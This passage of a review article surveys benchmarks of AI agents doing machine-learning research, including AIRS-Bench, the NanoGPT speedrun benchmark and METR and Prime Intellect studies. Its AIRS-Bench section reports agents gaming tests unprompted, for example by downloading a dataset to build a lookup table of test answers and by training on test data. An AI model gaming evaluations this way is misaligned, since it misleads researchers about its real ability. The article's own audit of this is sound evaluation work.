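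The 2025 agent, AIRA-dojo, was almost certainly tested with an older model than the 2026 agent, so some of the rise in medal rate from 25.8% to 57.8% is due to Gemini 3.0. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe all but one of their baselines as using Gemini 3.0, but the result they list for AIRA-dojo, 25.8% with a standard error of 1.3, is exactly what Toledo's team had reported with o3.

Contamination could also explain part of the gain from longer runs. The team acknowledges that more attempts may simply give the models more chances to reproduce a memorized winning solution.

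### Published records, and solutions that cheat

Kaggle contests are also not typical of research. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark from Meta, instead takes 20 tasks from recent machine learning papers and compares agents with the best published result on each. The first agents tested beat that result on 4 tasks.

AIRA₂ beat the published best result on 11 tasks, using eight GPUs for about 72 hours. The team then read all the solution code and judged that only 6 of the 11 wins were fair. Four of the six tasks involve predicting properties of molecules, and AIRA₂'s errors on them were 8% to 29% below the published best. The other two involve forecasting demand for ride-sharing and working out what a pronoun refers to. These counts use AIRA₂'s best run on each task. For one of the molecular properties, its average run was worse than the published result.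 The winning methods mostly combined known techniques, such as averaging several models, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues say they are not fundamental breakthroughs.

The other five solutions had unfair advantages of varying severity:

- On a set of questions about financial reports, one run downloaded the original dataset from GitHub, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored 100%, against a published best of 78%.
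- On a language-understanding task, the agent trained on data that included the test examples.
- For code generation, it chose a model that had probably seen the test problems in training.
- On two sentence-comparison tasks, it used models already trained for almost the same job.

Nobody had instructed the agent to cheat. Hiding the labels stops an agent from distorting its own validation score, but it doesn't help when the answers are on the public internet. There was a problem of this kind in every language or code task where the agent had beaten the record by using a large pretrained model or a public test set. The team could not have detected this from the scores alone and had to find it by hand.

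### Choosing which experiments to run

AIRA₂ gets better results partly by running more experiments. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., August 2026) describes an agent designed to choose its experiments better. A language model can write a training script in minutes, but running it may take hours, so the agent writes 15 candidate programs at each step and runs only one.

A research preference model chooses among the candidates by comparing them two at a time in a knockout tournament, using their plans, their code and the scores of earlier programs. A second version first spends about five minutes on small pilot experiments, such as training on less data or for fewer passes. The team tells this version it has 45 minutes because it otherwise tends to stop too early.

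Reading code was a fairly weak way to judge which programs were promising. In tests on 1,000 pairs of programs from past runs, GPT-5 picked the more promising one 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Five minutes of pilot experiments raised its accuracy to 79%, and four hours raised it only to 84%.

The team then added preference models to AIRA-dojo and ran it on AIRS-Bench, with one GPU for 24 hours and 10 seeds per task. The benchmark puts different measures on one scale:

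$$\text{score} = \frac{\phi(s)-\phi(s_{\min})}{\phi(s_{\text{best}})-\phi(s_{\min})}, \qquad \phi(s) = -\log_{10}|s-s_{\text{opt}}|$$

Here $s$ is the agent's result, $s_{\min}$ the worst result from any agent, $s_{\text{best}}$ the published best and $s_{\text{opt}}$ a perfect result. If the worst agent has 50% accuracy and the published best is 95%, an agent with 90% accuracy scores 0.70. If that agent halved its errors, it would match the published best and score 1.

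The average score was 0.684 without a preference model, 0.711 with one that only reads, and 0.729 with one that also runs pilot experiments. Running all 15 candidates and keeping the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748, so the pilot version captured about 70% of the possible gain. The reading version reached the old 24-hour score in 14.9 hours and the pilot version in 15.5. Better choices saved more than a third of the running time, which is some evidence against the view that computing power strictly limits automated research.

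The statistical evidence is thin, though. A randomly chosen run with either preference model beat a randomly chosen run without one about 59% of the time, but the 95% confidence intervals start barely above chance, at 50.7% for the reading version and 50.2% for the pilot version. The two versions were almost identical on this measure, so it is not clear that pilot experiments are worth running. The hours saved are also uncertain, because the reading version gained only 0.027 between hour 15 and hour 24, and a small error in the scores would shift the crossing point by hours. The 24-hour limit also excludes the language model's thinking time, although counting it would lower the reading version's score only to 0.708.

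Foster and colleagues report two new records, one on the pronoun task and one on a set of arithmetic word problems. Both solutions relied on pretrained Qwen models. The AIRA₂ audit had raised concerns about other Qwen models because their training data probably overlapped with the tests.

The team also let a preference model pick the final program, a step at which the 2025 agents had lost 9 to 13 points. The model did no better than picking the program with the highest validation score. Foster and colleagues attribute this to Hidden Consistent Evaluation, which they had already built into AIRA-dojo and which makes validation scores a good guide to test scores.

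## The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark: can agents reproduce known improvements?

Zhao and colleagues had agents reproduce improvements that people had already made to the training of GPT-2. This task is narrower than a Kaggle contest, where an agent can use any method that raises its score.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The improvements come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers train a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2 as fast as they can. Everyone uses the same hardware, a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Timing stops when the model reaches a loss of 3.28 on web text it has not trained on. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At a loss of 3.28, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about 1 in 27.

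Each record is a new training script that is faster than the previous one, so the records form a public series of working improvements. The first script took 45 minutes, and the 21st, from May 2025, took 2.93 minutes.

The changes vary a lot. Record 3 introduced the Muon optimiser and cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Muon adjusts each update to the model's weights so that it acts about equally strongly in all directions, instead of mostly along a few. Developers later used it in the far larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Record 12 cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03 by replacing the script's attention code, which lets the model relate each token to earlier ones, with FlexAttention, a newly released module. Record 18 mainly changed one number, lowering the cap on the scores the model gives to possible next tokens from 30 to 15.

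METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, sorted the 77 records up to March 2026 by where their ideas came from. By then, the training time had fallen 31-fold, to 1.43 minutes. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted techniques for 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the speedrun for 1.6-fold. The three factors multiply to roughly the total. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. The Meta benchmark covers the first 21, so it mostly tests whether agents can fit other people's techniques into a working script.

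### Nineteen tasks and one score

In each task, the agent gets the script behind one record and tries to match the next record. Zhao and colleagues left out one record because its whole gain came from a newer version of PyTorch, the library the scripts use. That leaves 19 tasks.

The agent may also get hints about what the humans changed, in the form of pseudocode, a text description, or a mini-paper that presents the change like a research article. The team tested each kind of hint alone, pseudocode with the text description, all three together, and no hints.

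DeepSeek R1 drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and edited them, but some mistakes remained. The text hint for the first task describes an increase in the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.0018 as threefold, when it is only 20%. An agent may score lower because it followed a faulty hint.

The score is the fraction of speedup recovered (FSR):

$$\text{FSR}_i = \frac{t_i - t'_{i+1}}{t_i - t_{i+1}}$$

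$t_i$ is the training time of the script the agent starts from, $t_{i+1}$ is the time of the next human record, and $t'_{i+1}$ is the time the agent achieves. For the Muon record, the two human times are 31.4 and 24.9 minutes. An agent that cuts the time to 28.15 minutes has saved 3.25 of the 6.5 minutes between them, so its FSR is 0.5. An unchanged script scores 0, a slower one scores below 0, and one that beats the human record scores above 1.

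The benchmark's overall result weights all 19 tasks equally, although the first record saved 13.6 minutes and the last saved about 3.5 seconds. In the last task, a one-second timing error would shift its FSR by almost 0.3. Zhao and colleagues reran the human scripts on their own cluster, which removes hardware differences but not random variation between runs.

### The experiment

The team tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as backbone models. Its scaffold extends AIDE's loop of drafting, debugging and improving. Each agent had at most 20 hours, with up to an hour for each training script.

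The agents searched in five ways. Flat search modifies the starting script separately in each attempt and keeps the fastest result. Tree search repeatedly writes three new versions of the fastest script so far. Forest search does the same but starts with three different drafts. AIDE and multi-AIDE also spend some steps repairing scripts that crashed. AIDE writes one version at each step, and multi-AIDE writes three.

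Combining 19 tasks, six hint settings, five search variants, four models and three seeds gave 6,840 runs, averaging about ten hours each.

### What the 2025 agents could reproduce

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. With hints, the results depended heavily on the model. These are the average FSRs across the five search variants, calculated from the team's published scores:

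| Hints | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Text | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Mini-paper | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Pseudocode and text | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| All three | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The best result was 0.46, from o3-mini with multi-AIDE and all three hints. Luck probably raised this score a little, since it is the highest of 120 combinations, each run with only three seeds. The same agent scored 0.43 with pseudocode alone, a difference within the noise. Even with the change written out almost line by line, the best agent tested reproduced less than half of the improvement.

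More explanation did not reliably help. On average, o3-mini did best with pseudocode and did worse when the team added text. R1 usually scored lower with a single hint than with none, probably because it introduced bugs when it tried to write the complicated changes. But with all three hints, it nearly caught up with o3-mini.

Claude sometimes produced large speedups, but more and more of its scripts crashed as the search went on. Gemini's scripts crashed less often but tended to leave out the change that would have made training faster. Both models averaged close to zero across the middle half of their scores.

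With one kind of hint, flat search usually did about as well as the variants that built on earlier attempts. This resembles the AIRA result that a better search policy hardly helped AIDE's original operators. But with all three hints, o3-mini scored 0.24 with flat search and 0.46 with multi-AIDE, and R1 scored 0.30 and 0.41. Building on earlier attempts may help more when the agent has many instructions to carry out and cannot get them all right in one attempt.

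Later records were harder to reproduce. For example, the human change in the FlexAttention record was mainly a move to a new library, which came out in August 2024, possibly too late for R1 and o3-mini to have learned about it in training. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave both models a blog post explaining the library, with examples of its use. R1's FSR fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and o3-mini's from 0.10 to 0.06, so missing information was evidently not the main obstacle.

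FSR measures speed, so an agent could score well with a different improvement from the one in the hint. To check for this, the team compared the agents' code with the human code, using a numerical measure of similarity and R1 as a judge. Scripts more like the human solution tended to recover more of the speedup, although the correlation was modest by the numerical measure.

### Building on its own code

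Researchers also have to build on earlier work, so a separate experiment made o3-mini, with multi-AIDE and all three hints, start each task from the script it had written for the previous one. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human script instead, it recovered about 60% of the second, so the difficulty was in continuing from its own code. The hints may have contributed, since they describe changes to a human script that the agent's script no longer matched. The scoring may also exaggerate the drop. By the published times, a script with 60% of the first speedup takes about 37 minutes, while the human one takes 31.4. If the team kept the human times in the formula, the agent had to cut more than five minutes before it could score above zero. The experiment also covers only one agent and three seeds, so it is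 weak evidence about whether agents' improvements can accumulate.

### Why rerunning the benchmark would not settle much

All four models have long been superseded, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The obvious next step is to run the benchmark on newer models, but those may have memorized the answers during training.

Zhao and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025. R1 and o3-mini reproduced the records so poorly that memory cannot have helped their agents much. METR (2026) reported in July that newer agents, started from record 12, seemed to draw on memory. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and began with value embeddings, the change behind record 14. GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to records 18, 22 and 24 without mentioning where they came from. Records 14 and 18 are both targets in the Meta benchmark, so a high score today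 could reflect recall as much as research skill.

Reproducing a record is also weak evidence that an agent could invent one. An agent that matched all 21 human records would have shown that it can reliably implement known improvements. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 later changes, each of which saved an estimated half a second to four seconds. Asking agents to find further improvements would now be a more informative test.

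### Agents that set records

They can. Agents have gone well past the 2025 results, although the newer tests use different rules and so give no updated FSR.

Four of the 77 records METR examined are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. The agents are Hiverge, Locus, Aster and Station, which specialist teams built for research and optimisation. Locus combined the steps of the loss calculation into a single GPU program. Station's team submitted a change to the training schedule, and the agent also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the script's settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

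METR judged all four contributions fairly shallow, but no shallower than a typical recent human contribution. Nobody outside the teams knows how much people guided the agents, or how many attempts failed first.

The company Recursive then announced in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) that its own automated system had set a record. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*, the system cut the training time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, nearly 3%.

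Published records leave out failed attempts, so METR tested what agents can achieve for a given budget. It started six agents from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100s for its experiments. METR then retested the results to rule out scripts that had only looked faster by chance. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvement, while GPT-5.5 had made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

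METR estimated from interviews and code that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1%. At that rate, people became better value than GPT-5.5 once spending passed $2,300, and better value than Opus 4.8 once it passed $3,300. These figures are rough. If 1% of human progress costs $1,000, both thresholds fall below $200, and if it costs $10,000, they rise to $9,400 and $14,400.

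The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but would have accepted changes worth about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's. The best of these was faster data loading, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the steps of its own runs. The maintainer rejected other changes as too closely fitted to the target, such as freezing part of the network once the loss came within 0.001 of 3.28.

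The agents also worked differently from people. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. Two leading human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records combined, and one of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

METR's agents achieved gains of about 1%, far smaller than the 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's in-house test, but they started from a script that people, and a few other agents, had already improved 77 times.

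NanoGPT-Bench, from the company Intology, is closer to Meta's no-hint setting. It gives agents about 2.7 days on eight H100s and no internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports that agents recovered less than 10% of what human contributors had achieved in five months.

### The optimiser track

Agents have done better on another version of the speedrun, where the goal is to reach the same loss in the fewest training steps. Contestants may change the optimiser and its settings but not the model or the data, and the time each step takes does not count.

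*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes giving two coding agents about two weeks and 14,000 GPU-hours on this track. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, got down to 2,930 steps, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, reached 2,950. Both beat the human record of 2,990.

They did so by combining and tuning methods that people had recently submitted, which they could read online. When the team required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. People also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. Claude Code kept stopping to ask for directions, despite instructions to continue alone.

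In August, Prime Intellect removed internet access and tested 18 models in 153 runs, some lasting more than a week. By then people had claimed a record of 2,600 steps. The agents started from 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

The share of the gap closed is similar to FSR, and 82% without hints is far above any result in the 2025 benchmark. But the share is based on training steps and FSR on training time, and a method that needs fewer steps may take longer over each one. Fable 5 also had almost nine days, compared with at most 20 hours for Meta's agents. The extra time mattered a great deal, since after 24 hours Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, less than the typical difference of 54 between two runs of the same model.

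GPT-5.5's results suggest how much access to other people's work can help. It got down to 2,950 steps in May, when it could read human submissions, but only to 3,234 in August, when it could not. It also had much less time in August, about a day, so lack of access cannot explain the whole difference.

Most of the August models came up with similar ideas, and the stronger ones were better at testing them. They repeated borderline experiments before deciding, removed parts that had stopped helping, and went back to ideas that had failed with an earlier version of the script. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made things worse individually but helped together. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

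None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was because the models are limited or because the task rewards many small adjustments.
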